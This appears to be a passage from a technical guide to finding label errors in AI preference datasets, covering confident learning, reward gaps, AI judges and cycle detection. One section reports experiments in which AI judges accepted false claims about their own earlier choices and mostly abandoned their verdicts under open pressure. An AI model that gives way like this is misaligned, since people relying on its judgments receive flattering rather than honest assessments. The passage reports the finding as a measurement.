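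A single flip rate can hide large differences within a dataset. If one source has an error rate of 5% and another of the same size has 25%, the combined rate of 15% describes neither. The auditor should therefore run the method separately for each annotator, topic or source that the file identifies. The simplest way is to train one model on all the data, then calculate the thresholds and counts separately for each group. The method then assumes only that the error rate is constant within each group, which is more plausible for one annotator answering factual questions than for a thousand annotators answering questions of every kind. This assumption still fails if a group contains both near-ties and clear-cut pairs.

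Error rates estimated for small groups are imprecise. For an annotator with 100 labels and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points even if the method identified every error correctly. HH-RLHF doesn't identify its annotators, so an auditor could only divide it by topic or by its helpfulness and harmlessness portions. A high rate for one annotator may also reflect unusual taste rather than mistakes. Jinadu and Ding (2023) found in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* that the labels a model fits worst are often minority opinions.

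### How well it finds real errors

Confident learning works well when the probability of each label error depends only on the true category, as the method assumes. Northcutt and colleagues switched 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to other categories in this way. The standard version of the method found 84% to 91% of the switched labels, and 67% to 78% of the labels it flagged had been switched.

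Real errors are harder to find. The researchers also ran the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and checked a random 500 of the labels it flagged. Of these, 58% had a real problem, including photographs that fitted two categories and categories that overlapped. On the Amazon reviews, the method correctly flagged a five-star rating on a review that told people not to waste their money. But it also flagged one-star ratings on sarcastic reviews, such as "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because the simple model behind the predictions misclassified the sarcasm as praise. A reward model that fails to detect a joke or a factual error could produce the same kind of false alarm in preference data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch between the errors that people recognised in CIFAR-10's original labels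 and those that confident learning flagged.

The most thorough test of confident learning on real errors used scanned documents. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 40,000 pages in the test set of a benchmark with 16 document categories and found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. They then ran confident learning with predictions from eleven models, and it estimated error rates of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. Between 40% and 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong, and it caught 10% to 23% of all the wrong labels. Flagging every disagreement between model and label caught more of them, 24% to 38%, with about the same precision.

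The most accurate of the eleven models caught the fewest errors. A likely reason is that a strong model also learns the mistakes labellers make consistently and predicts them on new pages. If annotators regularly preferred confident but false answers, a good reward model would probably learn to prefer them too, and those labels would look correct.

The ranking was more useful than the estimated error rate. Larson and Leach took the 4,719 lowest-ranked pages, as many as there were wrong labels, and found that 35% to 40% were mislabeled, about three times the rate in a random sample. An auditor of preference data should use confident learning to decide which pairs to read first, and estimate the overall error rate from a random sample of pairs.

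Flag rates can also rank groups in the wrong order. The method flagged 6% of pages labelled as letters and 9% of those labelled as presentations, but the actual error rates were 31% and 6%. An auditor who compared only the flag rates would have sent presentations for review instead of letters. The same could happen with annotators or sources, so it is worth reading a few random pairs from each group before concluding that one is worse than another.

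### Early studies of preference data

In 2023, two groups used automated methods to look for label errors in Anthropic's data. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) examined 11 datasets about harmful language. Seven of these applied different labels to the same collection of online comments, and four contained conversations with AI models. The researchers flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as errors. The highest rate was 15.11%, in the Harmless data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

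One alternative to confident learning estimates error rates without training a model on the labels. It uses an existing language model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the text's nearest neighbours, which are the texts with the most similar numbers. It assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label. Without errors, the three recorded labels would always match, so the method estimates error rates from how often each combination of labels occurs. It then flags the texts whose labels fit worst with those of their neighbours, up to the estimated number of errors. Like confident learning, it assumes that error rates depend only on the true label, at least among similar texts. It avoids the extra computation of cross-validation, but it depends on texts with similar meanings deserving the same label.

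The Harmless data violated that requirement. Zhu and colleagues split each preference pair into two conversations and labelled the less harmful one "harmless" and the other "harmful". They acknowledge that this added errors, since both conversations in a pair may be harmful. The two conversations usually differ only in the last response, so they are also likely to be close neighbours with opposite labels. The method estimated that a conversation had about a 50% chance of being labelled "harmless" whether or not it was truly harmless, which would make the labels uninformative. The 15.11% is therefore very weak evidence of how often annotators picked the wrong response.

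Splitting pairs also discards the annotators' comparison. The probe in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate when it classified a single response as chosen or rejected than when it compared the two responses in a pair.

Zhu and colleagues also ran their method on whole pairs, joining the two conversations into one text and using the label to record which was more harmful. The method flagged 5.4% of pairs. Using that figure instead of 15.11% would lower the average across the 11 datasets to about 5.3%. Yeh and colleagues preferred the rejected response in a much larger share of HH-RLHF pairs, 25%, although their sample also included helpfulness pairs. Zhu and colleagues don't report a human check of the flagged pairs, and they note that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective.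 The flagged pairs are therefore only suspected errors, and the true error rate could be higher or lower than 5.4%.

To test whether the cleaned labels were more useful, the researchers trained the language model Llama 2 to predict each set of labels, showing it every pair in both orders. Its accuracy was 70.3% with the cleaned labels and 63.7% with the originals, but each version was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and cleaned labels may be easier to predict. On test pairs where the original and cleaned labels agreed, the gain was only two points, from 70.2% to 72.2%. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out every test pair whose label the cleaning had changed, so it can't show whether those changes were right.

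Cleanlab, a company that sells software for finding label errors, examined HH-RLHF in April 2023. In a short article, *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, Mauck and Mueller (2023) showed two pairs that the software had flagged. In one, a user asked how to make a piñata. The rejected response explained how, while the chosen one only described what a piñata is. Mauck and Mueller also reported many more pairs in which the chosen response described a subject without answering the question. An auditor who sees such a pattern should look for a common source, such as one batch or a misunderstood instruction. Mauck and Mueller gave no error rate and didn't say how many flagged pairs were labeled correctly, so the article shows that the software can find real mistakes in HH-RLHF but not how reliably.

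Later researchers have mostly turned to other methods. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a confidence for each label and gives doubtful labels less weight in training. For example, one UltraFeedback prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen response started with the correct number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, and the method gave the label a confidence of 0.037. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including methods based on AI judges, reward models and simple measures of text quality, but did not include confident learning. Its results therefore don't show whether confident learning would find more errors in preference pairs than these methods.

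## Finding likely label errors with reward models and AI judges

Most later work on preference data uses a simpler test than confident learning, flagging a label when another model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. That model can be a reward model trained on the same dataset, a committee of reward models trained on other data, or a general-purpose language model used as a judge. These detectors are easy to run, but they flag many correct labels, so an auditor needs to measure how often that happens.

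### The reward gap

The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used it to look for errors in HH-RLHF:

1. Train ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different random order.
2. Calculate the gap for every pair with each model.
3. Average the ten gaps, and sort the pairs from lowest to highest.

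The pairs at the bottom of the list are the most likely errors. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one offers several strategies. The average gap is −5.86, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen response a 0.3% chance of being picked. In another pair, a user wants a running routine and both responses are short clarifying questions. The average gap is 0.003, which suggests a near-tie.

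About 25% of HH-RLHF's training pairs had a negative average gap. To test whether a low gap indicates a wrong label, Wang and colleagues sorted a validation set by gap, divided it into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of pairs in the lowest group, 54% in the group near zero and 96% in the highest. The pairs with the lowest gaps are therefore a good place to look for label errors, but zero is a poor cut-off because many pairs just below it are probably near-ties. GPT-4 and the reward models may also share biases, such as favoring long answers, which would inflate their agreement.

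The method assumes that most labels are right and that the errors are scattered, so that the models learn mainly from correct labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped 30% of HH-RLHF's training labels at random, and a small reward model's accuracy on the original test labels fell by only 4.5 percentage points. But the model also came to rely more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 to 0.29. In a very noisy dataset, the reward gap may therefore flag many labels just because the chosen response is short.

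Wang and colleagues calculated the 25% from pairs that the models had been trained on, so they may have missed some wrong labels that the models had memorised. Cross-validation would avoid this. Training each of eight models on a random half of the prompts would take less compute, and each pair would still have, on average, about four models that were not trained on it.

Yeh and Li also used eight models, but trained all of them on the full dataset. Cleaning HH-RLHF took just under 16 hours on four H200 chips, mostly for training. They treated a fixed share of pairs, those with the lowest gaps, as errors, and tried shares from 10% to 40%. An auditor who does this can't use the number of flagged pairs to estimate the error rate, because they chose that number themselves.

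### Committee voting

Committee voting uses reward models that other developers have trained. Yeh and Li picked six with high scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Each model votes against a label if it gives the rejected response a higher score. The auditor can flag a pair when at least four models vote against the label, or only when all six do. Scoring HH-RLHF took under six hours on the same four chips because the models needed no training.

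A committee helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 pairs contain 1,500 wrong labels, and each of six models independently prefers the worse response 20% of the time. The majority rule then catches about 1,350 of the errors and wrongly flags only about 140 correct labels. Requiring all six votes almost eliminates false alarms but catches just 390 errors. If the six models always made the same mistakes, either rule would catch 1,200 errors and wrongly flag 1,700 correct labels, the same as a single model. Real committees fall between these two cases, because developers often train public reward models on overlapping data.

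The method also assumes that the outside models apply the same standard the annotators were supposed to. A reward model that favours informative answers could vote against a correct label in HH-RLHF's harmlessness portion, where the task was to identify the less harmful response.

Some flags point to a problem with the prompt instead of the label. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had a weak prompt, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. The responses were often generic or made up, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

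### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that receives the prompt, both responses and written criteria. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 10, and flagged the label if the rejected response scored higher. This cost about $350 for HH-RLHF. Their criteria included "level of detail", which could count against a good short answer. An auditor should give the judge the same instructions the annotators received, or the closest available version.

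Yeh and Li presented the two responses in random order, but position bias can still cause mistakes on individual pairs. Suppose a judge always prefers whichever response comes first in 1,000 close pairs. With a random order, it will flag about 500. If the auditor runs every pair in both orders and keeps only the flags that appear both times, none will remain. Running both orders doubles the cost to about $700.

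Even in a fixed order, a judge's answers can vary. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, asked repeatedly to choose between two subtly different responses, sometimes picked each about half the time. Yeh and Li found a related problem when they read pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee had reached different verdicts. The two responses were usually similar in quality, and when both were harmful, GPT-4o's verdict was close to a coin flip. Allowing "tie" and "both are bad" as answers would keep many of these pairs off the list of suspected errors. (Judges that compare responses two at a time can also produce cycles.)

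### How easily judges change their answers

Some audits also ask the judge to explain or reconsider its choice. Wu's experiment suggests that this is risky. Fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 each compared the responses in 200 HH-RLHF pairs and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to explain why that response was stronger.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Some models apparently detected the switch only because their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, but six almost never accepted it, with or without their reasons.

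Open pressure had a much larger effect. In a separate test, Wu correctly stated which response the model had picked, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. (Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had mixed the false statement with the pressure.) Many HH-RLHF pairs are close and either choice may be defensible, so this rate doesn't measure how often the models gave up a correct answer. But a judge's agreement is weak evidence if the prompt reveals which answer the auditor wants.

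Models also tended to accept the false statement more often when they had first picked the response that HH-RLHF marks as rejected. An audit would flag those pairs, so a leading follow-up question could remove real errors from the list. An auditor should never show the judge the original label and should start a new conversation for each order and each repeat.

### Minority tastes and shared mistakes

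All three detectors can flag an unusual preference as an error. In the earlier example of 70 annotators who want the short answer and 30 who want the long one, a reward model scores the short answer higher, so every label from the 30 has a negative gap. The method then flags 30% of the labels, although nobody made a mistake. If one of the 30 clicks on the short answer by accident, the method misses that error. Training ten models doesn't help, because they all learn the same majority preference.

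This problem also complicates some of the evidence for using the reward gap to find label errors. Wang and colleagues trained new reward models only on the pairs with the lowest gaps, and the models did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing the labels improved the results. Widespread labeling mistakes would explain this, but so would a minority of annotators with consistently opposite preferences, because the validation labels come mostly from the majority.

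Committees and AI judges were trained on data from different people, so they may agree with this dataset's minority on some questions. But they also reflect the majority views in their own training data, and Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. If the file identifies annotators, an auditor should check whether a few of them account for most of the flags and whether their flagged choices share a pattern. An annotator who clicks at random will have about half of their labels flagged, with no clear pattern, whereas one who likes long answers will mostly be flagged for choosing them.

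Like confident learning, the detectors can miss mistakes that many annotators make, because a reward model trained on those mistakes learns to repeat them. An outside model can catch such errors only if it doesn't tend to make them too.

One way to reduce both problems is to compare the labels with a small set of trusted ones. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each training pair increased a reward model's errors on such a set. To find annotators' bias towards long answers, they used 2,629 trusted pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.80 at finding labels they had deliberately switched to favour longer responses. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough for good results, but the pairs had to resemble the data under audit.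 The score was only 0.62 when they came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF. The auditor still has to decide whose labels to trust, and a set that favours short answers will count against people who sincerely prefer long ones.

### Why estimates for HH-RLHF differ

Published figures cited as HH-RLHF's error rate range from about 13% to 39%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The highest comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from *CleanRM*.

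| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 13% | Random helpfulness pairs that human reviewers judged mislabelled, with ties counted separately |
| Song and colleagues | 14.9% | Random labels that an AI judge faulted |
| Zhu and colleagues | 15.1% | Single conversations from the harmlessness portion that didn't fit their neighbours' labels |
| Yeh and colleagues | 25% | Random pairs from both portions in which readers preferred the rejected response |
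| Wang and colleagues | About 25% | Training pairs with a negative average reward gap |
| Bai and colleagues | 37% | Pairs on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed |
| Pan and colleagues | 39% | Entries that confident learning flagged, probably single responses |

Ties account for part of the range. Min and colleagues' reviewers judged 13 of their 100 random pairs mislabelled and called another 18 ties. If they had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, they would have contradicted about 22 labels. Yeh and colleagues also allowed ties and still found 25%. Both samples were small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 13% and 25%. Some of the gap may arise because half of Yeh and colleagues' pairs came from the harmlessness portion, where poor responses are common.

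The 37% disagreement includes mistakes by the researchers as well as the crowdworkers. If every pair had a right answer and both groups were equally accurate, each would be wrong about 24.5% of the time (2 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.37). Wu infers an error rate of only 10% to 15% from the same disagreement. But under this simple model, the researchers would have to be wrong on 31% to 34% of pairs, more than twice as often as the crowdworkers. That seems unlikely, though near-ties could produce much of the disagreement without either group making a mistake.

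Pan and colleagues' 39% figure is the least informative about human error. They ran Cleanlab's confident-learning software on five datasets, rather than their own optimal-transport method, and divided the number of flagged entries by the total. They don't report having people check the flagged entries.

| Dataset | Entries | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
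| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half of 321,600. Pan and colleagues study reward models that rate one response at a time, so they most likely split each pair into two entries, one labelled good and one bad. This is an inference, because they don't describe how they labelled HH-RLHF or SHP, a collection of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

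If it is right, the software had to judge each response without seeing the one it was compared with, as in Zhu and colleagues' test on split pairs. Judging this way, it would flag many correct labels, such as those marking a mediocre response as better than a terrible one. A well-calibrated model that could pick the winner only 61% of the time would disagree with 39% of correct labels.

The other three datasets support this explanation. For these, Pan and colleagues split ratings of individual responses, such as helpfulness or severity of harm, into high and low. A model can reasonably predict such a label from one response, and the flagged share was only 1% to 6%. In SHP, a comment can beat one rival and lose to another, so the same text could appear with both labels. SHP's 47.77% is close to what random guessing would produce and doesn't show that nearly half of its preferences are wrong.

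Pan and colleagues' method uses the flagged share to decide how much data to ignore in training. They didn't train on HH-RLHF or SHP in their main experiments, but a developer who applied the same rule to SHP would discard almost half of it.

### Measuring a detector

An auditor can measure a detector's accuracy by having people read random samples of the flagged and unflagged pairs. Suppose a detector flags 1,500 of 10,000 pairs, and readers find errors in 60% of the flagged sample and 10% of the unflagged one. That implies about 900 errors among the flagged pairs and 850 among the rest, so the detector caught about half of the errors.

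| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| Errors in the sample | 60% | 10% | |
| Estimated errors | 900 | 850 | 1,750 |

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 60%. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,750, or 51%. The detector flagged 15% of pairs, which is close to the overall error rate of 17.5% only by coincidence, because it flagged 600 correct labels and missed 850 wrong ones.

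The unflagged sample should usually be larger than the flagged one, because an extra percentage point of errors there adds 85 errors to the total, compared with 15 in the flagged sample. If readers check 200 unflagged pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 10% error rate is about 4.2 points. The number of missed errors could then be from about 500 to 1,200, and recall from 43% to 64%, even if the figure of 900 errors among flagged pairs were exact. Checking 800 unflagged pairs narrows the range for recall to between 47% and 57%.

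Readers' mistakes also matter more in the unflagged sample, because most of its labels are correct. If readers misjudge 5% of both correct and incorrect labels, the true error rate among unflagged pairs would be 5.6% instead of 10%, and recall would be about 66%. Having a second person check every apparent error there would remove many of these false alarms. Readers should see the two samples mixed together, without knowing which pairs the detector flagged.

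Min and colleagues did part of this test on real HH-RLHF labels. Of the 100 pairs that their method ranked as most harmful to the reward model, reviewers judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. The error rate was 3.6 times that of the random sample, so the ranking would save a reader a lot of time. But deleting or reversing all 100 labels without reading them would have removed or corrupted 38 correct ones. The result doesn't measure recall, because the reviewers looked only at the top of the ranking.

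Researchers often measure recall by adding errors themselves and counting how many the detector finds. When Min and colleagues switched labels to favour longer responses, their method caught 5.3 percentage points more of the switched labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate, and 25.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such tests are easy to run, but they treat every original label as correct, so a real mistake that the detector finds is counted as a false alarm. The added errors may also be easier or harder to find than those that annotators make. Yeh and Li avoided both problems by judging detectors on how well language models performed after training on the cleaned data, but they acknowledge that this can't measure recall or the false-alarm rate.

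## Finding cycles in the comparisons

Confident learning, reward gaps and AI judges all test a label against a model's prediction, whereas cycles let an auditor test labels against one another. An auditor can find a circular triad, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, without a trained model or a second opinion. But the triad doesn't show which label is wrong, or whether any of them is. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists common sources of cycles: responses that differ in style but hardly in substance, questions with more than one defensible best answer, and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences.

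Suppose one annotator compares five responses to the same prompt, two at a time, and must pick a winner each time.

| Response | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| B | C, D | 2 |
| C | D, E | 2 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | B | 1 |

Nine of these ten labels fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E. The exception is E over B.

### Building the graph

The auditor draws a separate graph for each prompt, with a point for every response and an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A cycle is a path that follows the arrows back to its starting point, such as B → C → E → B. If the annotator judged a pair twice and gave different answers, the auditor should leave that pair out of the graph instead of drawing arrows both ways, and keep it as evidence of how consistently the annotator answers repeated questions.

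A tie has no winner, so its line should have no arrowhead. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) lists five patterns that three responses can form when at least one pair is tied.

| Labels | Consistent? |
|---|---|
| All three pairs are tied | Yes |
| A and B are tied, and both beat C | Yes |
| A beats both B and C, which are tied | Yes |
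| A beats B, B beats C, but A and C are tied | No |
| A and B are tied, B and C are tied, but A beats C | No |

The last pattern breaks the formal rule, but a careful annotator can easily produce it. The gaps between A and B and between B and C may each be too small to notice, while the gap between A and C is large enough to see. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) found that this happens often. Crowdworkers compared web pages for relevance to 12 search queries, with 12 pages per query and at least three workers per pair. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of triples were consistent. When they could call a tie, the figure fell to 75%, but almost all of the drop came from triples with ties. Triples without a tie were consistent 98% of the time, those with one tie 90%, and those with two or three ties only 32%.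 An auditor should therefore count cycles without ties separately from the other inconsistent patterns.

AI judges can produce ties even without a tie option. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdicts conflicted.

### One annotator or several

A graph of one annotator's labels shows whether that person's choices fit together. A graph of majority votes shows whether the group's choices do, which is a different question. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows:

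- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority votes form a cycle even though each annotator is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, and the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the two-in-three pattern it produces. Pooling votes can also hide a cycle. If two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and a third gives circular answers, the majority votes can still produce a ranking with no cycle.

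An auditor who knows which annotator made each comparison should build a graph for each annotator as well as a pooled graph. Cycles in one annotator's graph suggest slips, near-ties or shifting criteria, whereas cycles that appear only in the pooled graph suggest disagreement between annotators. If each comparison came from a different, anonymous person, the auditor can't tell these cases apart.

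Trained individuals can be very consistent. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees compared search results for 51 queries, without the option of a tie. On average, more than 99% of triples were consistent, and no assessor fell below 98%. The interface probably helped by keeping the preferred page on screen while showing the next one. Chat responses may also differ in more ways than search results do, so these figures are not a safe benchmark for preference data.

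### Collecting data that can reveal cycles

Few public datasets can contain a cycle, so an auditor will usually have to collect new labels, with the same person comparing at least three responses to each prompt.

Finding a cycle among three responses requires the comparison that closes the loop, as Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) note in *LFQA-HP-1M*. If an annotator picks A over B and B over C, only the choice between A and C can reveal a cycle. If B wins or loses both of its comparisons, the remaining choice can't create one. An auditor can skip that comparison to save money, but should still count the triple as consistent. Leaving such triples out would make the annotator look less consistent. An annotator who clicks at random produces cycles in 25% of all triples, but in 50% of those where the first two choices form a chain.

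Some common designs contain no closed loops. For example, a developer might compare a standard response A with each of B, C, D and E, but never compare those four with each other. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests for cycles have no power on such data, because some set of scores will always fit it perfectly. Four comparisons are enough to connect five responses, and each additional pair compared adds one independent loop, so comparing all ten pairs gives six.

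Full rankings hide cycles, just as numerical scores do. An annotator who sorts five responses from best to worst supplies ten preference pairs that can't contradict one another. The same is true of pairs derived from vote totals, as in SHP. Interfaces that skip comparisons by inferring the answer are harder to spot. Carterette and colleagues recommended this to save time, and cut the number of judgments for 15 pages from 105 to about 40. The inferred labels are consistent by design, so an auditor shouldn't count them as evidence of consistency.

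The annotator should also apply the same criterion throughout. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) shows how easily changing the criterion creates cycles. It builds them from UltraFeedback's ratings, for instance by comparing A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness, and C with A on honesty. Each label correctly identifies the response rated higher on that quality. An annotator asked to pick the "better" response can switch criteria in this way without noticing, so it helps to name the criterion or ask for a short reason. The auditor should also mix in pairs from other prompts so that annotators don't just remember their earlier choices.

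With a budget of 300 comparisons, an auditor could get 100 triples from 100 prompts with three responses each, or 300 triples from 30 prompts with five responses each. The 300 triples are less informative than their number suggests because triples from the same prompt can share a comparison, so one odd label can make several of them circular. Using more prompts gives a better estimate of how common cycles are, but having more responses per prompt makes it easier to find the label responsible.

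### Counting circular triads

If the annotator compared every pair and called no ties, the auditor can count circular triads from the win totals alone. In a consistent triple, exactly one response beats the other two. In a circular triad, no response does. A response with *w* wins beats both others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples, so adding this up over all the responses gives the number of consistent triples. The rest are circular:

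circular triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − sum of *w*(*w* − 1)/2

Here *n* is the number of responses. Five responses form 10 triples. A's four wins account for six consistent triples. B and C have two wins each and account for one triple each, while D and E have one win each and account for none. That makes eight consistent triples, so the other two are circular: B → C → E → B and B → D → E → B.

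The shortcut doesn't work if some comparisons are missing. The auditor can look only at triples with all three comparisons and calculate the share that are circular. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the share in the full set, provided that each pair was selected independently with the same probability and that the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers. If the annotator compared a random half of the pairs, only about one triple in eight would be complete. With five responses, that is barely more than one triple per prompt, so the auditor would have to combine triples from many prompts.

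### The coefficient of consistence

Two circular triads are a lot among four responses and very few among twenty. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced a coefficient that adjusts for this by comparing the count with the largest number possible:

coefficient = 1 − circular triads / maximum

The maximum depends on whether the number of responses is odd or even:

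- odd *n*: (*n*³ − *n*)/24
- even *n*: (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24

For five responses the maximum is (125 − 5)/24 = 5, so the coefficient in the example is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible, which is more than an annotator would usually produce by choosing at random.

The coefficient can take only a few values for small sets. With three responses it can only be 0 or 1, and with four it can also be 0.5. The formula also fails when the auditor counts triples with ties. Kułakowski shows that four responses can then form four inconsistent triples. This is twice the maximum in the formula, so the coefficient would be −1.

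A dataset can have few cycles on average but many on some prompts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular on average, but each judge produced at least one cycle on a third to a half of the documents. For one judge and document, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were circular. An auditor should report the average, the share of prompts with at least one cycle, and the prompts with the most circular triples.

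A high coefficient also does not mean that the labels are good. An annotator who always picks the longer response scores a perfect 1 if no two responses have the same length.

### Longer cycles

Circular triads are enough to detect inconsistency when the annotator has compared every pair, because the items in any longer cycle then include at least one circular triad. In the example, the items in the four-step cycle B → C → D → E → B include both circular triads. If the annotator had compared neither B with D nor C with E, each triad would be missing a comparison and the count would fall to zero, but the four-step cycle would remain.

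The auditor can find these cases by computing the graph's strongly connected components. A component is a group of responses in which the arrows lead from any member to any other. In the example, A forms one component and B, C, D and E form another. Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in time proportional to the number of responses plus the number of comparisons. If the graph includes no ties, any component with more than one response contains a cycle. The arrows between components never form a cycle, so the auditor can trust that A ranks above the other four responses even if the order of those four is unclear.

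Components are useful for finding a cycle but exaggerate how serious it is. Yu and colleagues measured inconsistency as the share of responses that belong to such a component, and reported 67.96% for the AI judge Qwen2.5-Max. By the same measure the example would score 80%, even though only 20% of its triples are circular and nine of its ten labels fit one ranking. The 67.96% also includes some components that exist only because of ties. Yu and colleagues drew each tie as arrows in both directions and excluded a component only if every pair in it was tied, so a group with two ties and one clear preference counted as inconsistent. Jahan and colleagues reported violation rates on triples of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Because these rates are based on triples and the 67.96% is based on responses, they don't show that Qwen2.5-Max is four times as inconsistent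 as Gemini-2.5.

### The fewest reversals

An auditor can also measure inconsistency by the smallest number of labels that must be reversed to remove every cycle. In the example, that number is one. The two circular triads share only the comparison between B and E, so reversing "E beats B" is the only single change that removes both. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D, E.

For a handful of responses, a script can find the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels by trying every possible ranking. Five responses have 120 rankings and eight have 40,320, and the number grows too fast for this to be practical on large sets. Computer scientists call the task of finding this ranking the minimum feedback arc set problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

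The smallest set of reversals may differ from the set of actual mistakes. If the annotator's real ranking is A, C, D, E, B, then "E beats B" is correct and the errors are "B beats C" and "B beats D". The method reverses "E beats B" only because that takes one reversal instead of two. In a single circular triad, reversing any one of the three labels removes the cycle, so the method doesn't show which label is wrong. It is therefore best used for deciding which pairs an annotator should look at again. Reversing or deleting labels on this basis alone may make the data worse.

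Gupta and Kumar tested whether removing cycles this way brought AI judges' rankings closer to human ones. Compared with counting wins, agreement on coherence rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. They conclude that the repair doesn't help when cycles are rare. But the test ranked only eight summarization systems, too few to settle the question. The rise and the fall were each 0.071 on a scale from −1 to 1, the change produced by reversing the order of one pair.

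### Splitting the data with HodgeRank

HodgeRank gives every response a score and measures how much of the data the scores leave unexplained. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) developed the method for large, incomplete sets of ratings. It treats each comparison as a number, such as +1 for a win, and uses least squares to choose scores whose differences match those numbers as closely as possible. The differences form the ranking part of the data, and what remains, the residuals, forms the cyclic part.

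When the annotator has compared every pair once, a response's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. In the example, A scores (4 − 0)/5 = 0.8, B and C score 0, and D and E score −0.4. Each comparison's residual is 1 minus the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the loser's.

| Comparison | Winner's lead | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
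| A over D, A over E | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| B over D, C over D, C over E | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B over C, D over E | 0 | 1.0 |
| E over B | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The largest residual, 1.4, belongs to "E beats B", the same label that the fewest-reversals method picks out. The two methods can disagree in larger graphs. Like the fewest-reversals method, HodgeRank can't single out a label in a lone circular triad, because all three residuals are equal.

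The auditor finds the cyclic share by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of the squared comparisons. Here that is 5.2 out of 10, or 52%. A perfect ranking of five responses has no cycles but would still have a cyclic share of 20%, so the 52% does not mean that cycles account for more than half of the data.

The 20% comes from coding every win as +1. If A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, the coding puts A one step above B and B one step above C, but A only one step above C instead of two. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons exactly. The cyclic share of a perfect ranking rises with the number of responses, from 11% with three towards 33% with very many.

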